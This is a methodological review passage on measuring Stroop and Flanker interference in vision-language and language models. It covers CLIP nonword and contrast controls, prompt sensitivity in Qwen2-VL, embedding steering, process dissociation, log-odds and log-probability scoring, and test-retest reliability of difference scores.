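CLIP might have scored 20% because letters of any kind disturb its colour naming. To test this, Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with nonwords such as GRIV and BLIR in the same font, size and position. CLIP gave the ink colour on 77.8% of 500 images. On another 9.8%, its answer matched both the ink and the nonword, because the nonword resembled the ink's name (BLIR in blue). CLIP's accuracy was therefore between 78% and 88%, depending on whether these ambiguous answers count as naming the ink, so most of the drop to 20% must come from the colour words.

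With a neutral score of 78%, interference accounts for roughly 58 points of CLIP's 80-point congruency effect and facilitation for 22. With a neutral score of 88%, they account for roughly 68 and 12. The nonwords weren't perfectly neutral, since 5.6% of the answers named the colour the nonword resembled.

In an experiment reported in the appendix, Teker and colleagues printed the nonword "zarp" in each of the ten inks and added "zarp" to the colour names that CLIP could choose from. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. Its good performance on the other nonwords had therefore depended on there being no caption that contained the printed letters.

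CLIP can fail the Stroop test just by giving higher scores to captions that contain the text in the picture, even if it doesn't represent RED as the name of a colour. This failure is quite different from human Stroop interference, because nobody who understands the question would give a nonsense string such as "zarp" as the ink colour. A neutral condition for a contrastive model should therefore have two versions, one with the neutral string among the answer options and one without.

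Neutral strings also separate conflict from other sources of difficulty. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that language models failed the colour Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. A list of coloured XXXX strings shows whether length alone causes the failure.

### Font, size and contrast

CLIP still favoured the word over the ink colour when Teker and colleagues varied the font size and weight. The share of answers naming the ink colour rose from 13% at 48 points to 33% at 108 points, where the word no longer fitted in the image. (Word and ink shares add up to 110% here, presumably because the ten congruent images count as both.) Font weight made little difference. SigLIP-2 read every word correctly at all sizes and weights.

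Contrast had a stronger effect. On incongruent images, CLIP gave the ink colour 12% of the time at high contrast, 17% at medium contrast, 32% at low contrast, and 100% when the letters were the same colour as the background. Teker and colleagues conclude that CLIP follows the word whenever it can read it.

That is plausible, but these changes affect more than legibility. Larger letters contain more coloured ink. In the last contrast condition, the background must have had the ink colour, or CLIP could not have named that colour. Arias and colleagues had already found that CLIP is biased towards background colours. Turning the word upside down, as Dunbar and MacLeod did with people, would make it harder to read without changing the amount of ink.

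### Nine ways to ask for the ink

Generative models take an instruction, so their failures could in principle be better evidence about control. Teker and colleagues asked six of them their deliberately ambiguous question about the colour of the word, but scored the answers as if it had explicitly asked for the ink colour. By that standard, LLaVA did best among the five models that received only this question, giving the ink colour on 54.4% of incongruent images. InstructBLIP gave it on 28.9%, and GIT gave neither the ink colour nor the colour named by the word on 18.9%.

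BLIP-2 named both the word and its color 31.1% of the time, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". This is a valid answer because the question was ambiguous.

The sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, received clearer instructions. When told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, it was right on 31.1% of incongruent images. A shorter question that didn't mention ignoring anything raised this to 60.0%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the written word may have drawn the model towards it. They then tried nine wordings, each with a request for a single colour name or something close to it.

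| What the prompt asked for | Ink answers |
|---|---|
| the color of the letters in this picture | 97% |
| only the color of the ink used in the image | 88% |
| only the ink color shown in the image | 83% |
| the ink color of the text in the image | 58% |
| the ink color of the printed word | 48% |
| the color of the ink, not the written word | 45% |
| the ink color of the letters | 37% |
| "read the image" and give only the ink color | 31% |
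| ink color only | 24% |

All nine figures are whole numbers, so they may be percentages of all 100 images. If they are, and the model got the ten congruent images right, the range on the incongruent images alone is about 16% to 97%.

Qwen2-VL's top score shows that it can see the ink color and report it despite a conflicting word, so its low scores elsewhere don't come from poor color vision. The scores in the table don't fit well with Teker and colleagues' explanation that the differences come from how specific and unambiguous the prompts were. "The ink color of the letters" is at least as specific as "the color of the letters", but it scored 60 points lower. No single word separates the high-scoring prompts from the low-scoring ones either.

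This is a serious problem for the claim that one model has more control than another. Qwen2-VL averages 57% over the nine prompts. A model that scored 57% on every prompt would look far better or far worse than Qwen2-VL, depending on which prompt a researcher picked. A fair comparison needs many prompts and should report the spread of their scores. The score on the best prompt is better evidence of what a model can do at all, provided that the researcher chooses the prompt on one set of images and scores it on another.

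When a prompt works poorly, it is unclear whether it fails to convey the task or conveys it but the model still answers with the word. The second case corresponds to a weak task signal in Cohen and colleagues' network. Running all nine prompts on nonwords would distinguish the two. If Qwen2-VL names the ink colour of GRIV nearly every time with each prompt, then every prompt conveys the task, and the differences between prompts on colour words reflect conflict. Congruent images can't show this because reading the word also gives the right answer. Teker and colleagues tested nonwords only on CLIP and SigLIP-2.

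They also suggest that scale and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) reduce the interference, and they describe Qwen2-VL as the largest of the six models. But they list Qwen2-VL at about 7 billion parameters and BLIP-2 at about 13 billion, and only Qwen2-VL received the clearer prompts. The newest generative model in the set dates from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about the VLMs people use at the end of 2026.

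### Word and ink in CLIP's embeddings

Teker and colleagues tested whether the bias originates in CLIP's image embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pictures. The simplest test compared each incongruent image with two one-word captions, such as "red" and "blue". The image embedding was closer to the caption naming the written word in 87 of 90 cases, and closer to the one naming the ink color in the other 3.

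A second analysis measured how far apart the embeddings of different images lie. For images i and j with embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ, the dissimilarity is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(i, j) = 1 − (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖).

Teker and colleagues computed this for every pair among ten solid colours, ten grey words and ten coloured words. Subtracting the solid-colour values from the coloured-word values gives the effect of adding words, and subtracting the grey-word values gives the effect of adding ink colour. Adding words moved the images much further apart than adding ink colour did.

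Finally, they tried to steer the model by editing an embedding directly. They averaged the embeddings of images that share a colour or a word, kept the dimensions that varied little within the group, and used the result as a vector μ for that concept. To turn "red" into "blue", they computed

E′ = E − μ(red) + μ(blue)

and counted a success if the edited embedding E′ was closer to the caption for blue than to the caption for red. Word edits succeeded for 100% of the pairs and ink edits for 36.7%. The word vectors were about twice as long on average (6.36 against 2.99), and the ink vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79.

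This supports the idea that CLIP has a strong word pathway and a weak ink pathway. It's less clear that the steering result explains the behaviour, because an ink edit leaves the written word in the embedding, where it can still pull the embedding towards its own caption, as it did in the original test. Teker and colleagues note that their method probably underestimates how well one can steer colour if CLIP spreads it over more dimensions than their vectors capture. An image embedding contains no instruction, so these results don't show whether a model can regulate its answers according to a goal.

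### When the model does a different task

A model can score badly on a test because it is doing a different task well instead of the intended one. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows this with the n-back task, a test of working memory. The participant sees letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. Earlier researchers found that GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, and concluded that its working memory had a limit of about three items, similar to people's.

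Hu and Lewis had the models name the earlier letter as well as report whether it matched the current one, which shows which letter the models were using for the comparison. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in 2-back. Nearly all its 2-back errors were the letter from one step earlier, so it was still doing 1-back. In a separate practice session, where it was corrected after each attempt, it failed to get two answers right in a row within ten attempts. If a human participant behaved this way, the experimenter would explain the task again rather than record a memory limit.

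A middle group of models understood the task at first but later stopped following it. Gemma 2 27B began with 2-back and drifted to 1-back about halfway through a sequence of 24 letters. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it drifted more. Llama 3.1 70B could infer the 2-back task from the instructions alone, and worked examples made it even more consistent. A low average can therefore come from never understanding the instruction or from failing to keep following it, and only the order of the errors distinguishes the two.

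The Stroop task is harder to diagnose in this way. A model that believes it should read the word and a model that loses out to the word while trying to name the ink both answer "blue" to BLUE in red ink. Three checks help:

- Neutral trials. A model that takes the task to be reading will answer "XXXX" to a row of coloured x's, or say that there is no colour word.
- Worked examples. These must be incongruent, because RED in red ink with the answer "red" is an equally good example of reading.
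- The share of word answers. Close to 100% suggests the wrong task, though a very strong word pathway could produce the same figure.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* uses a design that makes it easier to tell why a model answered wrongly. Each image contains two coloured words, side by side or one above the other, and the model names both ink colours in a fixed order. The two words never share a colour. If the second word is GREEN in yellow ink, a model that answers "green" has read the word instead of naming its ink, while a model whose answer fits the first word has responded to the wrong word.

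A model that understands the task may still fail because of how it has to answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. In two reasoning tasks, they either had the model generate an answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to fixed options. In two language tasks, they either asked the model a question about the text or measured the probability it assigned to the text itself. Models scored higher with the second, less demanding method, and the gap was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. If a small VLM shows a larger congruency effect than a big one, part of the difference may therefore come from the answer format.

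Hu and Frank distinguish reducing a test's demands from making the test easier. Using smaller numbers makes an arithmetic test easier, whereas replacing word problems with plain sums removes a demand on reading. They count inhibiting a response among the demands that can hide a child's abilities, but a Stroop task is meant to measure that inhibition. A researcher should therefore simplify the instruction and the answer format but keep the conflict between the word and its color.

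Hu and Frank's grammar test also shows how to control for a model's preference for one answer position. The model had to choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2, and they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always answers "1" then scores 50%, the same as guessing. Multiple-choice Stroop and Flanker tasks also need the order of their answer options varied in this way.

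### A Flanker task made of text

The Flanker task has most of the same difficulties, and the model must also find the target. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open, text-only language models strings of 5 to 11 letters. The model had to answer A if the middle letter was X or C and L if it was V or B. Accuracy on incongruent strings such as BBCBB was 40% to 60%, compared with 93% to 96% for people in earlier studies. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability on incongruent strings. De Langis and colleagues interpret these results as weak attentional control.

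As precautions, the researchers used thirty versions of the prompts, which made a large difference to Flanker scores, and verified that no two letters of a string ended up in the same token. But both worked examples in the published instruction, BBCBB and XXXXCXXXX, have C in the middle and A as the answer. Two examples with different targets and different answers would be better.

More seriously, they report no test of whether the models can find the middle letter. Suppose a model always responds correctly to the letter it takes for the middle one, but picks the wrong letter in half of the strings. All the letters in a congruent string call for the same response, so the model will get every congruent string right, but only half of the incongruent ones. Llama 3.1 8B comes close to this pattern, with 94.4% correct on congruent strings and 47.1% on incongruent ones, so its errors could come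 entirely from miscounting the letters.

The results with reasoning models are at least consistent with the idea that the models have trouble finding the middle letter. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way got 91.0% of incongruent strings right, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 63.8% to 98.5%. One chain of thought that de Langis and colleagues quote raises the possibility that the middle letter might be "the third in the sequence", which is true only of five-letter strings. The chains were also equally long for congruent and incongruent strings, and finding the middle is equally hard in both. If the models had needed the extra steps mainly to overcome conflict, the chains would probably have been longer for incongruent strings.

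Two changes would test the counting explanation. A researcher could ask for the middle letter of a string such as KDRHPMS, where every letter is different and none has an assigned response, so a wrong answer shows which position the model chose. The researcher could also put the target in brackets or at the start of the string. If the congruency effect disappears once the target is easy to find, the effect came mostly from the model failing to locate the target.

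A text version of the Flanker task keeps the competition between responses, because the flankers are still assigned a response of their own, but it loses the spatial part of the task. The letters in a string have an order but no distances like those the Eriksens varied, and inserting spaces between them adds tokens without separating anything in a visual field. LaBerge and colleagues' finding that people can narrow their attention to one place therefore has no direct counterpart in text.

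Presenting the task as an image restores the spatial layout but also creates a new version of the token problem. At close spacing, a single image patch may contain parts of both the target and a flanker. Researchers should test each spacing before using it by having the model name the middle letter among flankers that have no assigned response. If the model makes mistakes on this test, its errors on incongruent trials may be errors of vision.

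## Scoring interference when there are no reaction times

After confirming that a model can see the ink, read the word and find the target, the researcher still has to score its answers. Psychologists usually score conflict in milliseconds, because people who can take their time get nearly every trial right. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* explains that people without a time limit tend to answer once they feel confident, so their accuracy reveals little about what happened before that point. When people have to hurry, conflict can affect both speed and accuracy. In the Flanker task of *Investigating the Link Between Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Cognitive Control in Bilinguals*, participants took 394 milliseconds on congruent trials and 466 on incongruent ones, and their accuracy fell from 99% to 82%.

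### Response times, errors and caution

People can answer faster if they accept more errors, a tradeoff that Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces from insects to primates. Subtracting one condition from the other may not cancel out this tradeoff, though many psychologists assume it does. If it did, people who slow down more between conditions should also show a larger increase in errors. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, found an average correlation of only .17 between the two measures across 114 effects from 43 studies, with individual values from −.45 to .78.

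They explain this with models in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to respond. In the simplest version, evidence builds up at an average rate v with noise s, and the person responds when it reaches one of two boundaries a distance a apart. If it starts halfway between them,

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(av/s²)), and mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2s²).

A larger value of a means more caution. Suppose two people handle conflict equally well, both with v = 0.45 on congruent trials, v = 0.25 on incongruent trials and s = 0.1, but one is hasty and the other is cautious.

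| | Extra time on incongruent trials | Extra errors on incongruent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty (a = 0.08) | 38 ms | 9.3 points |
| Cautious (a = 0.16) | 131 ms | 1.7 points |

The cautious person shows more than three times as much interference in reaction times, while the hasty person shows about five times as much in errors. Subtracting the easy-trial score from the hard-trial score doesn't remove the effect of caution, because caution changes performance more on hard trials than on easy ones.

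Psychologists have ways of dealing with this. When Hedge and colleagues told people to emphasise speed, which leaves less room for differences in caution, the correlation between the two costs rose by .19 on average. *Social bilingual language use is associated with neural efficiency in inhibitory control* describes a Flanker task that adjusts the response deadline to each person's accuracy. In *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2021) instead fitted a model to each person's times and errors to estimate conflict, caution and general speed separately. They used only data sets with at least 200 trials per condition.

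A VLM that answers straight away gives a researcher nothing to fit such a model to. It does the same amount of computation to produce "red" whether or not the word conflicts, and the time it takes depends on the hardware. (Some researchers use model size as a stand-in for the time people get in forced-response experiments.)

Recording only the final answer loses more information. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 98.2% on every congruent trial and 88.1% on every incongruent one. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. This model would then score 100% in both conditions. If it instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy would be about 10 points lower on incongruent trials. The word can therefore influence the model considerably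 even when there is no congruency effect at temperature zero.

### CogBattery's Stroop results

The largest set of model scores with matching human data comes from text tasks. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 cognitive tasks to 54 language models with downloadable weights. The models came from 23 families and had 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. All but three answered without writing out any reasoning, and all ran at temperature zero.

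In the Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the ink, and the model had to report the label and ignore the colour word. Hou and colleagues gave the models the same trial sequences as three participants in a large human study, then compared the models' accuracy with that of 521 people from the study.

The models' accuracy was .926 on congruent trials and .555 on incongruent trials, compared with .976 and .925 for people. These four numbers and the share of incongruent answers that named the word are enough to compare several scores.

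| Score | Models | People | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent minus incongruent accuracy | .371 | .051 | 7.3 |
| Congruent minus incongruent log-odds | 2.31 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| Incongruent answers that name the word | .376 | .042 | 9.0 |
| Incongruent errors that name the word | 84% | 56% | 1.5 |

All of the measures point in the same direction, but they give different sizes for the gap between models and people. The share of errors that name the word is the easiest to misread, because it depends on the number of possible answers. With three colours, random errors would name the word half of the time, and with ten colours only one time in nine. The share also doesn't reflect how often errors happen, so a model that makes one mistake in a thousand trials scores 100% if that mistake names the word.

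Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess interference over people was much smaller. Their accuracy difference was .043 larger than the human one (95% interval −.031 to .142), and three of the nine showed more interference than people. They still gave the word more often than people did, by .089 on average. Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between interference and parameter count across the whole set, so these results don't establish that size removes the effect.

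No people took the written version. Both of its features are words, so long practice at reading no longer favours one over the other, as it favours the word over the ink colour in the original task. The human figures also come from timed experiments, and people could probably have made fewer errors by slowing down. The sevenfold difference is therefore between different tasks as well as different test takers.

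### Ceilings, floors and log-odds

Accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero, so the same amount of conflict lowers accuracy by different amounts depending on how accurate a model is without conflict. For this reason, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models perform as their instruction load grows, analyses the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), rather than the probability P. Log-odds can take any value, and separate contributions to them can be added up. In the table below, conflict always lowers the log-odds by 2.

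| Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points |
| 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 points |
| 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 points |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that the third model has over twenty times as much interference as the first. Conversely, equal drops in accuracy can correspond to very different drops in log-odds. A five-point drop from 99% to 94% lowers the log-odds by 1.84, whereas one from 75% to 70% lowers them by 0.25.

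Log-odds are infinite at 100% accuracy, so researchers often add half a trial to the right answers and half to the wrong ones. Ten correct answers out of ten then give log-odds of 3.04, and a hundred out of a hundred give 5.30. Two perfect models would get different scores just because one saw more images. Log-odds don't remove the effect of caution either. In the evidence model above, the log-odds of a correct answer are av/s², so conflict lowers them by 1.6 for the hasty person and 3.2 for the cautious person. The cautious person therefore looks worse at handling conflict, which reverses the ranking by accuracy.

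The appropriate score depends on how conflict affects the response. If a word adds a fixed amount of evidence for the wrong answer, as in Cohen and colleagues' network, the log-odds difference stays roughly constant while accuracy differences shrink near the ceiling. If the word determines the response on a fixed share of trials, the accuracy difference measures that share directly. Nobody knows in advance which description fits a given VLM, so it makes sense to report both scores along with the raw accuracies.

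Neither score helps when a model is guessing. In Hou and colleagues' Flanker task, with arrows typed as text, conflict raised the error rate by .125 in models and .059 in people, a difference that was not reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on congruent trials, where all the arrows point the same way. Interference in those 18 was .319 above the human value, or about .378. For the mean over all 54 to be .125, the other 36 must have averaged almost exactly zero, so the overall mean combines strong interference in some models with guessing in the rest.

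Selecting models by their congruent accuracy could exaggerate the effect, because a model that scores well on congruent trials by chance is more likely to be selected and also gets a larger difference score. Hou and colleagues therefore repeated the selection on separate trials and got a similar excess (.341 to .352). They also point out that a model can pass the congruent test by reporting the flankers, so passing doesn't prove that it understood the task.

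### Process dissociation

Process dissociation estimates how often the word determines the response. Larry Jacoby developed it for memory research, and he and Stephen Lindsay applied it to the Stroop task in 1994. The calculation needs accuracy rather than response times, so they made people respond before a deadline. Balota (2026) reviews the method's history in *Attention, memory and consciousness*.

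Let w be the probability that the word captures the response, and u the probability of naming the ink correctly when it doesn't. On a congruent trial, a captured response is correct anyway. On an incongruent trial, it is always wrong. So

congruent accuracy = w + (1 − w)u

incongruent accuracy = (1 − w)u.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w, and dividing incongruent accuracy by 1 − w gives u.

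For Hou and colleagues' models, w = .926 − .555 = .371, and u = .555/.629 = .882. For people, w = .051 and u = .925/.949 = .975. On this account, the models would name the right colour 88% of the time if the word never captured the response, and most of the gap between models and people arises because the word captures the models' responses more often.

The estimate of .371 is close to the observed proportion of incongruent answers that named the word, .376. This comparison tests the estimate because the calculation uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which wrong answer was given. The match is slightly worse in people, with an estimate of .051 and an observed proportion of .042, possibly because some of their errors are missed responses, which name no colour.

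The derivation assumes that capture and colour naming are independent, meaning that u is the same whether or not the word would have captured the response. It also assumes that w and u are the same on congruent and incongruent trials. Lindsay and Jacoby tested independence by looking for changes to the task that affect only one estimate. Making the colours harder to see changed only the colour estimate. Changing the proportion of incongruent trials affected mainly the word estimate, which was .56 when most trials were congruent and .30 when most were incongruent. The corresponding colour estimates were .84 and .88.

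Critics have disputed the independence assumption since the 1990s. In memory experiments, Curran and Hintzman found that the two estimates were correlated, and Jacoby and Shrout replied that such correlations can arise merely from averaging over people or items. In *Stroop Process Dissociations*, Trainham, Lindsay and Jacoby (1997) answered criticism by Hillstrom and Logan with a counter model that makes the same assumptions. The model shows that a workable theory of the Stroop effect can include these assumptions, but not that they are true of people, and they need to be tested again for VLMs.

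Averaging accuracies across models before calculating u can distort the model results too. Suppose one model scores .95 in both conditions, and another scores .90 on congruent trials and .16 on incongruent ones. Their values of u are .95 and .62, which average .78, but averaging the accuracies first gives u = .88. The estimate of w is .37 either way. The figure of .882 for Hou and colleagues' models could therefore be too high for the typical model, and it would be better to calculate u for each model before averaging.

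When congruent accuracy is 100%, u is uninformative because the formula gives u = 1 no matter how many incongruent trials the model gets wrong. In Teker and colleagues' test, CLIP scored 100% on congruent trials and 20% on incongruent trials, so w = .80 and u = 1, yet it named the ink of nonwords only 78% to 88% of the time. Ten congruent images are too few to distinguish u = 1 from u = .80. With w = .80 and u = .80, expected congruent accuracy is 96%, and a model with that accuracy would get all ten right about two times in three. If the assumptions hold, u should equal accuracy on neutral trials, so a good neutral condition is a direct test of them.

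A high w may not reflect capture. In de Langis and colleagues' text Flanker task, Llama 3.1 8B's scores of 94.4% and 47.1% give w = .473, but miscounting the letters could explain all of its errors. Process dissociation does separate capture from poor colour naming in a Stroop task. Even there, however, w equals p(1 − c) in the formula from the beginning, so a low w could mean either that the model overcame the word or that it never processed it.

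### Answers that don't fit the format

Some answers are neither the target nor the distractor. A model may refuse, write a sentence about both features, or return an empty string. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, first estimate the probability that the model gives a valid answer. Then, using only the valid answers, they estimate how much less often the model follows the task rule on incongruent trials.

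The method was developed on a text version of the Implicit Association Test. Congruent trials pair categories according to a stereotype, such as men with careers, and incongruent trials pair them the other way. Three models from 2025 each answered 320 trials. More than 98% of answers were valid throughout, and valid answers were equally common in both conditions. In the gender and career version, interference was 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3), 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4 for GPT-5, whose interval included zero. The effects disappeared when the condition labels were shuffled, as expected.

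Since nearly every answer was valid, the first stage made little difference to these results. It could matter a lot for VLMs. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 congruent trials right, with no invalid answers. On 100 incongruent trials, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and gives 20 invalid answers. The interference effect is 35 points if the invalid answers count as wrong, but 20 points if they are left out.

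The smaller figure isn't necessarily better, because BLIP-2's answer "The word BLUE is written in red" may be a product of the conflict itself. If a model gives such answers mostly on the images where the word interferes most, excluding them removes the most informative trials. Researchers should report the rate of valid answers in each condition and, if the rates differ, give the effect both with and without the invalid answers.

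### Measuring interference in log-probabilities

If a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can measure the influence of the distractor even on trials the model gets right. Wang (2026) does this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a text task that gives a familiar word a new meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" in a glossary, then asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital". A neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a word such as "class", which has no strong link to either answer.

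For each prompt, Wang calculates the margin

S = log P(target) − log P(distractor),

and defines interference as the average neutral margin minus the conflict margin. For the model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the neutral margin in this example averaged 16.64 over six neutral words, and the conflict margin was 8.03. Interference was therefore 8.61, which means that the familiar meaning of "doctor" cut the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of about 5,500.

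Accuracy would not have shown this effect, because even with the conflict the model would pick "hospital" over "forest" only about once in 3,000 draws. Averaged over all items, interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested and ranged from 1.31 to 2.71.

If the target and the distractor were the only possible answers, S would equal the log-odds of a correct answer. When there are other answers, S ignores them, so it can be high even if the model gives most of its probability to a third answer. Checking the combined probability of the target and distractor would reveal this, but software sometimes makes that difficult. When Hou and colleagues reread answer probabilities for a different task, they could see only the 20 most probable tokens. Only 41 of 51 models had both options among those tokens for at least half of the items.

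Answer length also affects the score, because an answer of several tokens gets a lower total probability than a comparable single token. Wang therefore also averaged over tokens. The overall result held, but the effect changed from +0.34 to −0.59 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on items that redefined words as their opposites. A Stroop researcher can avoid the issue by choosing colour names that are single tokens in every model.

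It also helps to look at the target's and the distractor's probabilities separately, not just the margin between them. Wang copied internal activations from neutral prompts into conflict prompts to see what would restore the lost margin. Activations from the wrong item made distractors like "hospital" much less probable, but they lowered the target's probability even more, so the margin shrank further. A drop in the distractor's probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has resolved the conflict.

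Comparing models by this score raises a problem similar to that of caution, because some models spread their probability more widely than others. If one model's margins are all twice another's, its interference is also twice as large, even though the distractor reduces the margin by the same proportion in both. Dividing interference by the neutral margin would remove this kind of difference, and gives 52% in the "doctor" example. The same correction works for the hasty and the cautious person, since conflict reduces each person's congruent log-odds by 44%. Dividing is only safe when the neutral margin is large and well measured, because dividing by a small, noisy number makes the score noisier.

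## Checking that the score is reliable

Noise in a score matters most for the claim that one model has more cognitive control than another. With enough trials, noise averages out of the mean congruency effect. But a ranking depends on the differences between models, which may be far smaller than the effect itself. Psychologists ran into this problem when they began using Stroop and Flanker scores to compare people.

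### Testing the same people three weeks apart

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) examined whether well-known experimental tasks rank people consistently. Fifty undergraduates in one study and 62 in another did a Stroop task, a Flanker task and two other tasks in two sessions three weeks apart. The Stroop and Flanker tasks each had 240 congruent, 240 neutral and 240 incongruent trials per session. In the Stroop task, students pressed one of four keys to indicate the ink colour. In the Flanker task, they indicated the direction of an arrow with other arrows or plain lines above and below it.

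Hedge and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect everyone, such as getting faster with practice. Error variance comes from changes in one person's score relative to the others. After exclusions, 47 students remained in the first study and 56 or 57 in the second. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

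| Score | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker, extra time on incongruent trials | .40 (.12 to .61) | .57 (.36 to .72) |
| Stroop, extra time on incongruent trials | .60 (.31 to .78) | .66 (.26 to .83) |
| Flanker, extra errors on incongruent trials | .58 (.35 to .74) | .72 (.57 to .83) |
| Stroop, extra errors on incongruent trials | .48 (.23 to .67) | .44 (.20 to .63) |

Psychologists often call a reliability of .60 good and .80 excellent, though some require at least .70 to use a cognitive task in treatment research. Most of these scores are below .70, and the intervals are wide. The low reliability isn't simply due to the students being too alike, because a questionnaire about impulsivity had reliabilities of .70 to .89 in the same two samples. Changes in the students over the three weeks don't seem to be the main cause either, since reliability was similarly poor when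 Hedge and colleagues compared trials within a session.

### Why an effect that everyone shows can rank people poorly

The Stroop effect is one of the most dependable effects in psychology. Hedge and colleagues note that a large replication project, Many Labs 3, found it in every attempt. They use the term "reliability paradox" for cases where an effect is dependable but the ranking of people by the size of their effect is not. Experimenters want everyone to show roughly the same effect, because variation between people makes the average less certain, but ranking people requires them to differ.

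A task that gives stronger evidence of an average effect can be much worse at ranking people. Suppose 50 people complete two tasks, each with an average effect of 60 milliseconds, and the measurement error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If the true effects on the first task have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the average is 19 standard errors above zero, but reliability is only 10²/(10² + 20²) = .20. If the true effects on the second task have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the average is only 9.5 standard errors above zero, but reliability is .80.

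Hedge and colleagues' results fit this account. The Flanker time score had the same measurement error in both studies, 15 milliseconds, but its reliability was .40 in the first and .57 in the second. If we ignore shifts between sessions, this implies that people's true effects had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds in the first study and 17 in the second. The Stroop time score had a larger measurement error, 21 milliseconds in one study and 24 in the other, but was more reliable because people differed more.

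Low reliability is a problem when comparing groups, although some researchers have suggested that it matters only when comparing individuals. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows this with simulations and algebra. Noise leaves the average difference between two existing groups unchanged but widens the spread within each, so the standardised difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If reliability were .40, a true difference of 0.80 standard deviations would appear as 0.51. Comparing large VLMs with small ones therefore doesn't avoid the problem of an unreliable score.

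### What subtraction removes

People who respond quickly on congruent trials usually respond quickly on incongruent ones too. Experimenters subtract one response time from the other to remove this general speed. But general speed accounts for much of the reliable difference between people, and the noise from both conditions stays in the resulting score.

Suppose that scores in the two conditions have the same variance V, a mean reliability R and a correlation r, and that their errors are unrelated. The difference score then has a variance of 2V(1 − r), of which 2V(1 − R) is noise. The stable share is

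reliability of the difference = (R − r)/(1 − r).

If both conditions have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .85, the difference between them has a reliability of .05/.15 = .33. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, do the same calculation with a correlation of .80, which is typical of their laboratory's Stroop data, and get .50. They add that only 25% of such a score's variance reflects the construct, but the figure should be 50% because reliability is already a share of variance. If the reliability of the two conditions fell to .80 while they still correlated at .80, all the variance in the difference score would be noise.

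Error scores can remain reliable after subtraction. In Hedge and colleagues' Flanker task, the difference in errors between incongruent and congruent trials was more reliable than congruent errors alone, because people made few congruent errors and the difference mostly reflected incongruent ones. When VLMs make no errors on congruent trials, the congruency effect equals the error rate on incongruent trials, so subtraction does not reduce reliability.

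Dropping the subtraction would make most scores more reliable, but they would then also include general speed or accuracy. Hedge and colleagues point out that such a score might correlate with other tests for reasons unrelated to conflict.

### How many trials it takes

Reliability also depends on the number of trials. Let τ be the standard deviation of people's true effects, σ the standard deviation of a single person's response times within a condition, and L the number of trials per condition. An average over L trials has an error variance of σ²/L, and the difference between two such averages has twice that, so

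reliability = τ²/(τ² + 2σ²/L).

With illustrative values of τ = 25 milliseconds and σ = 200 milliseconds, reliability is 625/(625 + 1,600) = .28 at 50 trials per condition and 625/(625 + 200) = .76 at 400. Reaching .80 takes 512 trials per condition. For a given number of trials, reliability depends only on the ratio of τ to σ. The ratio of .125 used here is realistic, since *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (Kucina, Wells and colleagues, 2023) cites a median of .13 from a large sample of conflict studies. Any statement of the Stroop task's reliability therefore needs to include the number of trials.

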